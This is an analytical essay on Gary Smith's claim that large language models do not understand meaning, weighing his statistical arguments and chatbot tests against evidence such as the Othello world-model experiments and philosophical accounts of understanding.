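# Gary Smith's argument that AI and large language models do not understand meaning

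## Gary Smith's claim and the reasoning behind it

Gary Smith is an economist and statistician, the emeritus Fletcher Jones Professor of Economics at Pomona College in California. Since 2018 he has argued that computers, including the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process words and numbers without knowing what they mean or how they relate to the world.

Smith came to AI from statistics. His research covers stock market anomalies, statistical fallacies and the misuse of data, and his first book on AI, *The AI Delusion* (2018), treats AI largely as a new way of making old statistical mistakes. He wrote *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019) and *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020) with the statistician Jay Cordes, and then *Distrust* (2023) alone. In Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion*, he summarized the message of *The AI Delusion* as the danger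 that "we think computers are smarter than us" and so trust them with decisions they should not make.

Most of Smith's writing on AI now appears in Mind Matters, a site sponsored by the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where he is a senior fellow. The center's appeal for donations, printed under his articles, contains the phrase "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", roughly the view that human beings differ in kind from machines. So the publisher has a stake in his conclusion. But his arguments are mostly statistical, and readers can assess them without taking a position on human exceptionalism.

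### How a language model produces text

Smith's recent articles concern large language models (LLMs), the systems that write a chatbot's answers. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. The network takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the word that follows in the text and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step over an enormous quantity of text.

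To produce text, the system picks the next word at random according to the network's probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds the word to the text and runs the network again. After "I can't chop down that tree with this axe because it is too", a network might give "small" a probability of 60% and "blunt" 25% (these figures are invented). Most runs would then continue with "small" and some with "blunt", so the same question can get different answers.

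After this training, a network continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the network further on answers that people have written, on people's ratings of its replies, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. In Mind Matters (2023), Smith briefly described LLMs as using patterns in huge text databases "to predict likely word sequences". This description fits the first stage better than the second, but he has since discussed post-training as well.

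### Three claims that Smith makes together

Smith says that LLMs are unreliable, that they do not understand, and that scaling them (adding data, parameters and computing power) will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that handles cognitive tasks in general at least as well as people do. He connects these claims most closely in *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, published by Mind Matters. He writes that LLMs are unreliable because "they do not know how words relate to the ...", and that more scale will not fix this.

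Understanding, reliability and general intelligence are different things, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. A pocket calculator is reliable but understands nothing, and Smith praises computers for fast, error-free calculation while denying that this is intelligence. A tired student who understands averages can still get one wrong. An LLM could also fall short of general intelligence for some other reason, such as a lack of long-term memory, even if it understood every word.

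The evidence in the Core Problem article mostly concerns reliability. Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A car dealer's bot agreed to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. A New York court sanctioned lawyers whose ChatGPT-written filing cited cases that did not exist. These failures cost people money, but Smith gives no count of the conversations that went well, so the cases cannot establish an error rate. They also cannot establish that a lack of understanding caused the failures, since human agents who know what a fare is misstate fare rules too.

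Smith makes three objections to the suggestion that post-training will fix the problem. The first is that the experts who do the training cannot anticipate every prompt. The second is that many real decisions depend on subjective probabilities, which he thinks an LLM cannot reliably generate and a trainer cannot supply in advance. The third is that following instructions, he says, is not general intelligence. The first objection depends on the assumption that training on some prompts does little for others, which needs to be tested.

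### Nigel Richards, Watson and machine translation

Smith's favourite comparison for a computer handling language is Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who has won French-language Scrabble championships without understanding the French words he plays. In a podcast interview that appears in Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a “fraud”*, Smith told the computer engineer Robert J. Marks that for Richards "it's just a big mathematical puzzle", and "that's what computers do with words".

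The comparison shows that someone can excel at a word task without knowing what the words mean. But Scrabble is an unusual task to generalise from, because its rules reward spelling and placement, and Richards would not score higher if he learned French. A good answer to a question about bereavement fares, by contrast, depends on meaning. The comparison cannot settle whether a system can become good at that sort of task from word patterns alone, which is what Smith and his critics disagree about.

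Smith held this view before chatbots became popular. In the same interview he discussed Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Smith said Watson could answer a question about the sixteenth president by finding the words "sixteenth president" next to "Abraham Lincoln" in an encyclopedia-like source, without understanding what a president is. Another clue asked for a city, saying that its largest airport was named after a Second World War hero and its second largest after a battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago, and Smith thought it had failed to identify what "its" referred to.

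He connected that failure to Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by knowing how the world works. The axe sentence above is his example. People know at once that the axe is too small because they know what axes and trees are. At the time, computers scored about 50% on such sentences, no better than guessing, against a target of 90%. Language models have since passed that target, so this evidence no longer supports his argument. He added that translation programs match word for word and sentence for sentence, and sometimes return "absolute gibberish".

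When GPT-3 arrived, Smith applied the Richards comparison to it too. In *The Great American Novel Will Not be Written by a Computer*, published in Mind Matters, he borrowed a test by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University. In the test, a thirsty person with a cold has accidentally added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Smith reasoned that the training text must contain many passages where similar words precede a death. That is plausible, but he inferred it from the output alone.

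### From mining numbers to mining words

The reasoning behind these examples predates LLMs and comes from Smith's work on data mining, the practice of searching data for statistical patterns without first stating a hypothesis. He argues that the number of useful relationships is limited, while coincidental ones multiply as people record more variables, because each new variable can match others by chance. The more variables a search covers, the less likely it is that a given pattern it finds is useful. Smith calls this the paradox of big data.

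A person can reject many coincidental correlations by thinking about what the variables represent. Smith mentions a study of Donald Trump's tweets in which more frequent use of the word "with" correlated with a lower share price four days later for Urban Tea, a Chinese tea distributor. Anyone who knows what tweets and tea companies are will suspect a coincidence, but an algorithm has only columns of figures. Smith writes that the column headings might as well be random strings of characters.

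To illustrate the paradox, suppose that 10 variables predict an outcome and that a search detects all of them, using the usual statistical threshold, which lets an irrelevant variable through 5% of the time. With *m* irrelevant variables, the share of detected variables that are real predictors is 10 / (10 + 0.05*m*). The last column below adds a second test, at the same threshold, on data not used in the first.

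| Irrelevant variables | False finds | Real share of finds | Real share after a second test on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 67% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 17% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2% | 29% |

The paradox is the fall from 67% to 2%, which depends on the number of real predictors staying at 10 while the number of variables grows. If real predictors turned up among the new variables at the old rate, the share would not change, so the argument relies heavily on the premise that useful relationships are limited.

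The last column is a difficulty for Smith. A second test removes most of the false finds and a third would remove nearly all of them, and neither requires the algorithm to know what its variables refer to. A stricter threshold has a similar effect if there are enough observations to keep the real predictors from dropping out too. So ignorance of meaning does not by itself prevent an algorithm from separating real patterns from coincidences. Knowledge of meaning provides a quick and easy filter, because an economist can dismiss the tea company today without waiting for more tweets. This filter is most useful where fresh data are scarce, as in stock markets, which have only one history. Retesting also becomes less reliable if the searcher keeps trying new candidates until one passes.

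Smith then extends the argument to language, saying that LLMs mine words as the older systems mined numbers. He argues that they cannot tell a true statement from a false one because they do not know how their text relates to the world. He had made this point in December 2022, in Mind Matters' *Large Learning Models Are An Unfortunate Detour in AI*, adding that the answers still sound convincing.

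The data-mining argument applies only partly to language models. A coincidental word pattern should fail on text the model has never seen, and developers test their models on new text. The concern about truth is harder to dismiss, because a stable pattern in what people write can reflect a common mistake, and next-word prediction rewards a model for repeating it.

### The "debt" trading rule

Smith's best-documented case of data mining gone wrong is a trading rule based on Google searches, which Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and H. Eugene Stanley published in 2013. According to Warwick Business School, where Preis worked, they took 98 search terms, many of them financial, and tested whether changes in search volume between 2004 and 2011 came before moves in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies. The rule was to bet against the index for the next week if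 searches for a term rose above their recent average, and to buy it if they fell below. The team had reason to expect a link, since worried investors may look for information before they sell.

The best term was "debt". Trading on it would have returned 326% from January 2004 to February 2011, against 16% for holding the index, according to InvestmentNews' *Can Google predict the market?*. Smith gives the annual returns as 23.0% and 2.2%. He then followed the rule for the next seven years, and it returned 2.81% a year while buy-and-hold returned 8.60%.

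Within months, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), two quantitative finance researchers at the École Centrale Paris, questioned the study. In *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, they pointed out that it had no out-of-sample period, meaning no data held back for checking. They also looked at t-statistics, which compare a rule's average return with the size of its random variation. Luck alone produces a value above about 2 or below about -2 roughly 5% of the time. In the original study, "debt" had a t-statistic of 2.3, and "color", which nobody wrote about, had one of 2.2.

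Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed then tried a similar rule on 200 medical conditions, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. "Bone cancer" scored 2.4 and the arcade game "Moon Patrol" 2.7. This illustrates Smith's paradox on a small scale, since about five of 98 useless terms should look significant by chance. With other keywords, other assets and a more careful method, the pair did find some predictive information in search data, though the returns were unimpressive beside those of the index fund.

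A later study fits Smith's argument less well. Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, reran the "debt" rule on data from 2008 to 2017 and found, as Smith had, that it stopped working, with returns flattening after 2012. But they also tested a rule that picked new search terms every week purely by their correlation with the Dow, and it returned 499% over the period, compared with 61% for buy-and-hold. Smith regards this constant switching as a symptom of failure. When the chief scientist of a hiring-software company praised its algorithm for changing variables as correlations came and went, Smith answered that causal relationships would have persisted.

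Zhong and Raghib also asked 100 people to rate how closely the terms related to finance. The terms their program selected most often generally rated higher than those it rejected most often, although the program had no information about what the terms meant. This is some evidence that an algorithm can favour sensible patterns without access to meaning. The 499% figure is less trustworthy because it comes from a simulation on past prices, ignores trading costs even though the rule trades weekly, and includes the years on which the researchers tuned their model.

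### Funds that AI runs

Smith also uses the results of real-money investment funds as a financial example. In Mind Matters' *Illusions*, he counts ten funds launched with AI making every decision. By the end of 2024, all ten had done worse than the S&P 500, and five had closed. They lost an average of 1.50% a year, while the index returned 8.55%. Of 44 partly AI-run funds, in which people could override the system, 34 lagged the index and ten beat it, and the average shortfall was 5.31 percentage points a year.

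An earlier count in Scientific American's *Don't Trust AI for Important Things Such As Investment Decisions* found similar results through the end of 2023 for 11 fully and 43 partly AI-run funds. The article attributes these results to the algorithms' inability to judge whether a pattern is plausible. An algorithm might trade on a correlation between share prices and low temperatures in Antelope, Montana, because it does not know what either one is.

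Most human fund managers also trail the index, even though they understand what a temperature is. *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio, 2025) reports that 87% of actively managed American large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 over five years and 91% over twenty. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) puts the figure at 79% for 2025 alone. The 77% rate for the partly AI-run funds Smith cites is therefore ordinary. Even ten failures out of ten would not be very unusual, since if each fund had an independent 87% chance of lagging, all ten would lag about one time in four.

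The size of the shortfall is better evidence for Smith. The average large-company fund trailed the index by about 2.5 points a year over five years, and the fully AI-run funds trailed by ten. Part of that gap may come from the choice of benchmark, since the S&P 500 is an index of American shares and at least one of the funds invested globally. The Daily Upside's *AI-Run ETFs Keep Missing the Mark*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of at least 13 AI-run funds, attributes a year of poor results mostly to their holding too little in AI companies, a kind of mistake human managers often make too. The funds' results are a good reason not to trust an algorithm with one's savings, but they are weak evidence about understanding, and many of the funds began before chatbots and used other kinds of AI.

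### Present methods, or any computer?

Smith's claim could mean that no computer will ever understand anything, or only that computers built by present methods do not. The philosopher Edward Feser took it in the first, stronger sense. His *Review of Smith's The AI Delusion* (2019) links to his City Journal article, which compares a computer to a slide rule. The person using a slide rule does the calculating, and the instrument comprehends nothing. Feser argues that the meaning of a computer's symbols likewise comes from its designers and users. In his view, better software would not help, because software does not do the kind of thing people do when they perceive or think.

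Feser opens by ruling out real intelligence only "so long as the basic assumptions of the field remain unchanged", but he closes by saying, without that condition, that machines "will always remain infinitely dumber" than people. If the slide-rule argument works, it applies to any machine that manipulates symbols, however its makers train it.

Smith's own wording is usually more cautious. In *AI Is Still a Delusion* he says that computers are "currently unable to distinguish between coincidental and causal patterns". The *Scientific American* article calls AI unreliable for important decisions "until AI algorithms understand what words mean", which suggests that such understanding is possible. In February 2025 Smith (2025) wrote that more pre-training or post-training would not give LLMs human cognitive abilities, "not this year, not next year, perhaps never". Two months later Smith (2025)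 wrote, without the "perhaps", that LLMs will "never be reliable enough" for complex situations where mistakes have serious consequences, but he made this claim only about LLMs.

Smith comes closest to Feser in a podcast transcript from Mind Matters (2025). When told that AGI will never happen if it has to include creativity, he replies, "No, I don't, either." Within a few sentences, though, he turns to what language models cannot do "as currently structured". He seems to be making a claim about present methods while personally doubting that AGI with creativity will ever happen.

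The choice affects what could count as evidence against Smith's claim. If Feser is right about slide rules, no performance by a computer, however good, is evidence of understanding. But Smith puts questions to chatbots and treats their wrong answers as signs that they do not understand, so he must also accept right answers as some evidence that they do.

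## The case that learning word patterns can produce understanding

Smith has replied by name to two writers who think that language models understand something. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, headed Google's AI group in Seattle and had access to LaMDA, a chatbot that the public could not use. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he claimed that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He meant that if no observation could separate real understanding from fake, people should stop talking about the fake kind. He conceded that LaMDA had no body, senses or preferences of its own, and that it was "bullshitting" when it named a favourite island.

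His evidence was a set of conversations with LaMDA. When he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", LaMDA said that the bottle had broken. When he dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it said that the violin had broken. The fragile object comes second in one sentence and first in the other, so word order does not show which object broke. In another conversation, Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves, and Bob moves them under a cushion. LaMDA correctly said that Alice would look in the drawer first. Getting this right requires distinguishing where the glasses are from where Alice believes they are.

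Agüera y Arcas thought text could teach this because the web is full of descriptions of things falling and breaking. He compared LaMDA to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote about colours through their associations, such as pink with a baby's cheek. But Keller had felt a baby's cheek, so some of her words already had grounding, meaning a connection to the things they refer to. Her case shows that language can extend a partly grounded vocabulary, but not that it can supply grounding from nothing.

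In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), Smith answered that the conversations were impressively coherent but that the program, like the French-language Scrabble champion, did not know what its words meant. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2022), in *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help*, asked Smith and Agüera y Arcas to try each other's questions on their own chatbots, asking each question three times with no special settings. Smith tried Agüera y Arcas's questions on GPT-3 and got poor answers. Agüera y Arcas did not reply, so nobody learned how LaMDA would have handled Smith's questions. A commenter who appears to be Smith wrote under the post that guessing the next word is "a parlor trick".

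The other writer is James Somers, who published "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" in the *New Yorker* in November 2025. According to the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, Somers defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen, and finds that next-word prediction resembles this. A compressed model stores a general pattern instead of every case, as a line of best fit replaces a thousand points on a graph with two numbers. Somers does not believe that ChatGPT has an inner life, but he thinks it "seems to know what it's talking about". He asks how convincing an illusion of understanding has to be before we stop calling it an illusion.

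Smith replied in Mind Matters that "an illusion is an illusion, no matter how well it is crafted". A magician may perform a convincing mind-reading act, but nobody should trust the magician to read minds outside the theatre. He added that a line of best fit predicts new points only if the old ones reflect a real regularity.

### Testing the magician analogy

Changing the conditions of a performance can reveal whether it depends on a hidden cue. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws on the famous case of a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse was reacting to small movements by the people who questioned it, and it failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

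In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", like that of a theatre audience, and "aggressive probing", like that of a rival magician. Agüera y Arcas's published exchanges are mostly friendly, although the bottle and violin questions are mildly probing.

Language models have had mixed results when researchers have given them unfamiliar or altered problems. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, gives an example of success in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*. Someone asks a language model how to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances on top. The model gives a correct order, though the question was presumably not in its training text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives a contrary example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday,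 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the five kiwis doesn't affect the total. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with this kind of irrelevant detail than on the originals.

So these models' performance carried over to new cases much better than a conjuring trick does, but less well than we would expect from a person who understood the sum. The analogy also assumes part of what Smith wants to prove. We call mind-reading an illusion because we have independent reasons to think the magician is using some other method. With a language model, the dispute is about whether its method amounts to understanding.

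In 2022 Smith also compared GPT-3 to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure from the 1770s whose cabinet concealed a chess master. The comparison works against him, since the figure could win unscripted games only because something inside the cabinet could play chess. Smith suspected that OpenAI's human contractors played a similar role by writing good answers by hand to questions GPT-3 had got wrong. That could explain a better answer to an old question, but not a good answer to a question nobody had asked before.

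### Prediction on unseen text

Smith's data-mining argument is weaker for LLMs than for share prices, because fresh text is plentiful. A developer can set aside millions of pages before training and test the network on them afterwards.

The grade measures how much probability the network gave to each word that came next. If the next word is "small" and the network gave it 60%, the penalty is −log₂(0.60), or 0.74 bits. At 5%, the penalty is 4.3 bits. Coincidences learned in training raise the penalty on new pages, so a network with a low average penalty on those pages has learned mostly patterns that hold beyond its training data.

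A language model cannot predict text just by storing sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words, and most long passages in new text have never appeared before. To predict how the story about Alice's glasses continues, it helps to keep track of the glasses and of what Alice knows. The most important step in the case against Smith is that representing the part of the world a text describes may be an efficient way to predict the text.

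But the unseen pages come from the same kinds of source as the training pages, so a good grade does not guarantee good performance in an unusual situation. Good prediction also does not always require understanding. Under Gelman's post, a commenter who claimed to have worked at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies wrote that it made "lots of money" from predictions without knowing why they worked. Smith accepts that a student's score on one test can predict the score on another, because both depend on how well the student knows the material. But leaking the answers to one test would not raise the score on the other, and a program that had learned only the correlation would wrongly predict that it would.

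### The Othello experiments

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it represents what its text describes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. The researchers wrote each game as a list of squares and trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next square. The training data contained no rules or picture of the board. Each playable square was one of 60 "words", since the four central squares start with discs on them.

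After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the network had not memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

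They then looked for the state of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At its best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from what the network had learned and not from the probe.

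A probe can also find information that the network never uses. So the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed that a disc had switched colour, and then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves.

The probe's error rate of 1.7% over 64 squares is about one wrong square per board, so either the representation was imperfect or the probe could not recover it perfectly. A simpler type of probe, which can only add up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that a 2023 follow-up got the error of these simpler probes below 10% by classifying discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether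 they were black or white.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. To avoid relying on probes, they looked for a mathematical transformation that would line up one model's internal representations with another's. The match was up to 99% accurate, even though they had not specified which items corresponded. They concluded that all the models had learned the layout of the board.

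| Training games | Illegal predictions, one move ahead | Illegal predictions, two moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 34–77% | 71–100% |
| All championship games (about 140,000, less those held back for testing) | 3–14% | 22–37% |
| All random games (millions) | under 0.1% | 3–6% |

The ranges cover all seven models, with and without earlier training on ordinary language. That earlier training often made the results worse. The models did much worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, and they needed a huge number of games to become reliable, whereas a person can learn the rules of Othello in a few minutes. Still, the experiments refute the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can never represent what those sequences describe. We cannot infer from them how much of the world a chatbot represents, because Othello is a small world with exact rules, and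 the training data covered it very thoroughly.

### A map of Manhattan that does not fit together

Vafa and his colleagues found that a network can predict well and still lack a coherent model. They trained one on street directions in Manhattan, and the routes it gave between different points were accurate 99% of the time. They then used its answers to reconstruct the map it would need for them to make sense. That map had streets that do not exist, jumps across Central Park and diagonal roads through the city's grid. Vafa told Harvard that turning right gave him one map and turning left gave him "a completely different map of Manhattan".

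In another test by the same group, a model predicted the orbits of planets well, but the law of force the researchers recovered from it was not Newton's law of gravity. Vafa's explanation is that these systems memorise and apply many separate rules. This usually works, but such a system is likely to struggle when, for example, a closed street forces a detour unlike any route in its training data.

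This is better evidence for Smith than most of his own examples, because it shows a network performing well without a coherent model in a case where the researchers knew the true map. It does not contradict the Othello results, because the Othello probes tested whether the network held information about each square, while the Manhattan test checked whether all of a network's answers fitted a single map. A network could pass one and fail the other. Vafa calls the world models of current LLMs "lacking" but expects researchers to improve them once they can measure their quality.

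### Whether meaning needs more than text

Even a perfect internal map might not be enough for meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for this in 2020, with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut one person off and reply in their place. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and can't give a useful answer.

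The story is unconvincing as a prediction about chatbots, because their training text contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever send each other. But Bender and Koller also use it to make a point about reference, arguing that a system with no contact with bears cannot intend to talk about them, whatever text it produces. Hilary Putnam's example of an ant supports a similar intuition. If an ant crawling in sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, most people would deny that it has made a picture of him, since it knows nothing about him.

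One reply is that people often refer to things they have never encountered. We can talk about Aristotle, for example, because we defer to other people's use of his name, and perhaps a language model can do the same. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and that LLMs have no such intentions.

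Hattangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman, Sita, who says that a bat is stuck in the window. She means the animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though everyone around her can see a bat of the other kind, so her intention must help determine what "bat" meant. If she were only repeating someone else's remark, that person's intention would determine it. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else. Their conclusion depends heavily on the premise that LLMs have no suitable intentions. Someone who thinks that having intentions consists in behaving in certain ways would not accept that premise.

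Others treat understanding as something a system can have in part. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish accounts that define understanding as having the right internal model from accounts that define it as having certain abilities. An account can also require conscious experience or a certain history, such as contact with the things in question. To show why the choice matters, they imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score would choose the look-up table, while someone who cares about internal structure would choose the equation because it captures how distance depends on time.

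A wider test would bring the two judgments closer together, since the table has no entry for a time that nobody measured. Similarly, the more varied the new cases a language model handles, the harder it is to explain its success by something like a look-up table. On either kind of account, a model could partly understand some things, as the Othello networks arguably understand the board.

### What would satisfy Smith

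Smith's wording fits more than one of these accounts. His usual complaint, that LLMs do not know how words relate to the real world, suggests that understanding requires reference. But in 2022 he called the ability to understand and react to novel situations "a benchmark of genuine intelligence", which is a test of ability. In his reply to Somers, he explained that people know what an average is because they understand how it changes when someone adds or removes values. This is close to a view that Chen and colleagues attribute to the philosopher James Woodward, that understanding is fundamentally the ability to say what would happen if things were different.

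Smith's arguments best fit a definition of understanding as having a working model of what the words describe, one that gives right answers in new cases. By this definition, the Othello experiments are evidence against his conclusion and the Manhattan map is evidence for it. If text can never supply meaning, as a stricter definition holds, neither result would affect his conclusion, but that definition would not support what he says about reliability. Hattangadi and Schoubye, for example, call the models' outputs meaningless but accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

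Training on images would probably meet only part of Smith's demand. In 2022 he quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 had no grounding in "video, real-world physical interaction, or human feedback", and seemed to treat these as what it lacked. Developers have since trained models on images and human feedback, but he still objects. He cites GPT-5's attempt to draw a possum with five labelled body parts as evidence that it does not know how words relate to the physical world.

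Smith's own statistical argument suggests that the ability to act would help more than pictures would. Pictures are more data in which to find correlations, while a system that can act can change one thing and observe the result, which is how experimenters separate causes from coincidences. Post-training on programming tasks already includes a little of this kind of experimenting, because the model's code either works or fails. Newport points out that a language model's network does not change after training, so a chatbot cannot keep learning from its own experiments as a person does. A robot that learned by handling objects would go further towards answering Smith's complaint about correlation and causation, but Hattangadi and Schoubye would still ask whether it intended anything by its words.

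## Smith's question tests and what they show

Smith tests chatbots by asking them short questions that he thinks any sensible person could answer, and publishing the replies. He has done this with successive generations of models since January 2022.

### GPT-3 and the stairs, 2022

In January 2022 Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. One answer was yes, because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". Another was that it depended on whether he had a TV. The other two were a plain no and a plain yes. On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times, as he reported in Mind Matters.

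He then looked for new questions that GPT-3 would answer badly, and easily found some. Its answers included the claims that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller, and that a box is easier to catch because boxes are larger. Its answer to whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat was that it depended on the situation. When Smith repeated seven such questions the next day, all seven answers were better.

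These changes made Smith suspect that OpenAI's contractors, about 40 people hired to label training data, were writing good answers by hand. OpenAI told the reporter Katyanna Quach that it did not "hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Andrew Gelman, who had repeated the claim on his blog, added a note that Smith now said he was mistaken.

The contractors' work went into post-training, and the network still generated each reply itself. Around that time OpenAI made a version with this post-training the default, which could explain the general improvement since January. The overnight changes might have happened without an update, because GPT-3 sampled its answers and Smith was repeating questions it had just got wrong. If it had an 80% chance of answering each question well, it would answer all seven well on the second day about one time in five, with no change to the model. If the chance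 was only 50%, that would happen less than 1% of the time, and an update would be the more likely explanation. The cause remains unclear.

### A suitcase and three cards, 2023

In *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence* (Salon, 2023), Smith asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard what "it" refers to when a trophy does not fit into a suitcase "because it is too small". The answer is the suitcase, but both chatbots chose the trophy.

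This question, like Smith's sentence about the axe and the tree, is half of a Winograd schema. In the other half, "large" replaces "small", and "it" refers to the trophy. Bard identified the question as a Winograd schema but in effect answered the "large" version, saying that trophies are typically larger than suitcases, so the trophy must be too big. (Salon printed that explanation as an unmarked paragraph, but Bard wrote it, not Smith.)

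Smith wrote that a real artificial intelligence would have to pass Winograd schema challenges. Language models had arguably already passed them on the standard collections. According to Melanie Mitchell's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, December 2021), three computer scientists proposed the test in 2012, and the winner of a 2016 competition got 58% right, little better than guessing. GPT-3 reached nearly 90% in 2020. By the end of 2021, the best models scored about 97% on one widely used set, roughly the same as humans.

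Mitchell did not accept this as evidence of humanlike understanding. A sentence in which a sports car passes a mail truck "because it was going faster" is easy for a system that has learned only that "sports car" and "fast" often occur together. In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built a set of 44,000 sentences and removed those that a simple program could solve by such shortcuts. Scores fell at first, but within two years the best models scored close to 90%, compared with 94% for people. In a follow-up study, models got credit only when they got both sentences in a pair right, and they did much worse than people.

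Paired scoring is a fairer test than Smith's single sentence, since a model that always picks the trophy gets only one sentence of the pair right. Still, his result shows that good benchmark scores did not guarantee a right answer from the chatbots the public was using.

Smith's other question in the Salon article was a probability puzzle. A box holds three cards. One is red on both sides, one is blue on both sides, and one is red on one side and green on the other. Someone picks a card and a side at random, and that side is red. How likely is it that the other side is green?

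Three faces are red, and each is equally likely to be the one showing. Two of them are on the red-red card, so only one has green behind it, and the answer is 1/3. The answer 1/2 is tempting because two cards have a red side, but the red-red card is twice as likely as the red-green card to show red.

ChatGPT answered 0. It began sensibly, then mixed up the red-red card and the red-green card. It later put the probability of seeing red, given that green is on the back, at 0 instead of 1, which made the whole product zero. This answer contradicted an earlier step, where ChatGPT had correctly stated that the other side must be green if the card was the red-green one. Many people would get the puzzle wrong too, but they would be unlikely to call a green back impossible. Bard's answer was also wrong. Smith reported one try on each chatbot.

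### GPT-5 in 2025

In early 2025 Smith asked four models about a "new" version of tic-tac-toe in which the players rotate the empty grid 90 degrees before they start. The rotation doesn't change the game, but OpenAI's o1 recommended rotating the grid left as the harder option for expert players. The results appeared on Gelman's blog in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025).

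He repeated the test when GPT-5 came out in August and published the exchange in Mind Matters as *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025). This time the reply included the correct point that the rotated game is mathematically identical to the ordinary one, but also the claim that people would find it harder. When Smith asked which rotation would confuse people most, GPT-5 ranked 90 degrees right first, then 90 degrees left, then 180 degrees. An empty grid looks the same after all three rotations, so none of them would confuse anyone.

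Smith thinks this is his most telling example. He concluded that GPT-5 did not know that rotation has no effect on the game. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5 had stated the symmetry and explained it, but failed to apply it to what a player would see. By asking for a ranking, Smith also implied that the rotations differed, and GPT-5 accepted that premise.

Smith gave GPT-5 two more prompts that month and described them in Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?*. In one, he asked whether to borrow $24,000 for a car at 10% over one year or at 1% over twenty. GPT-5 recommended the one-year loan because its total interest is lower, about $1,300 against $2,500. But a borrower who takes the twenty-year loan keeps most of the money for years and can invest it. Smith calculated that any return above 0.48% a year makes the twenty-year loan better.

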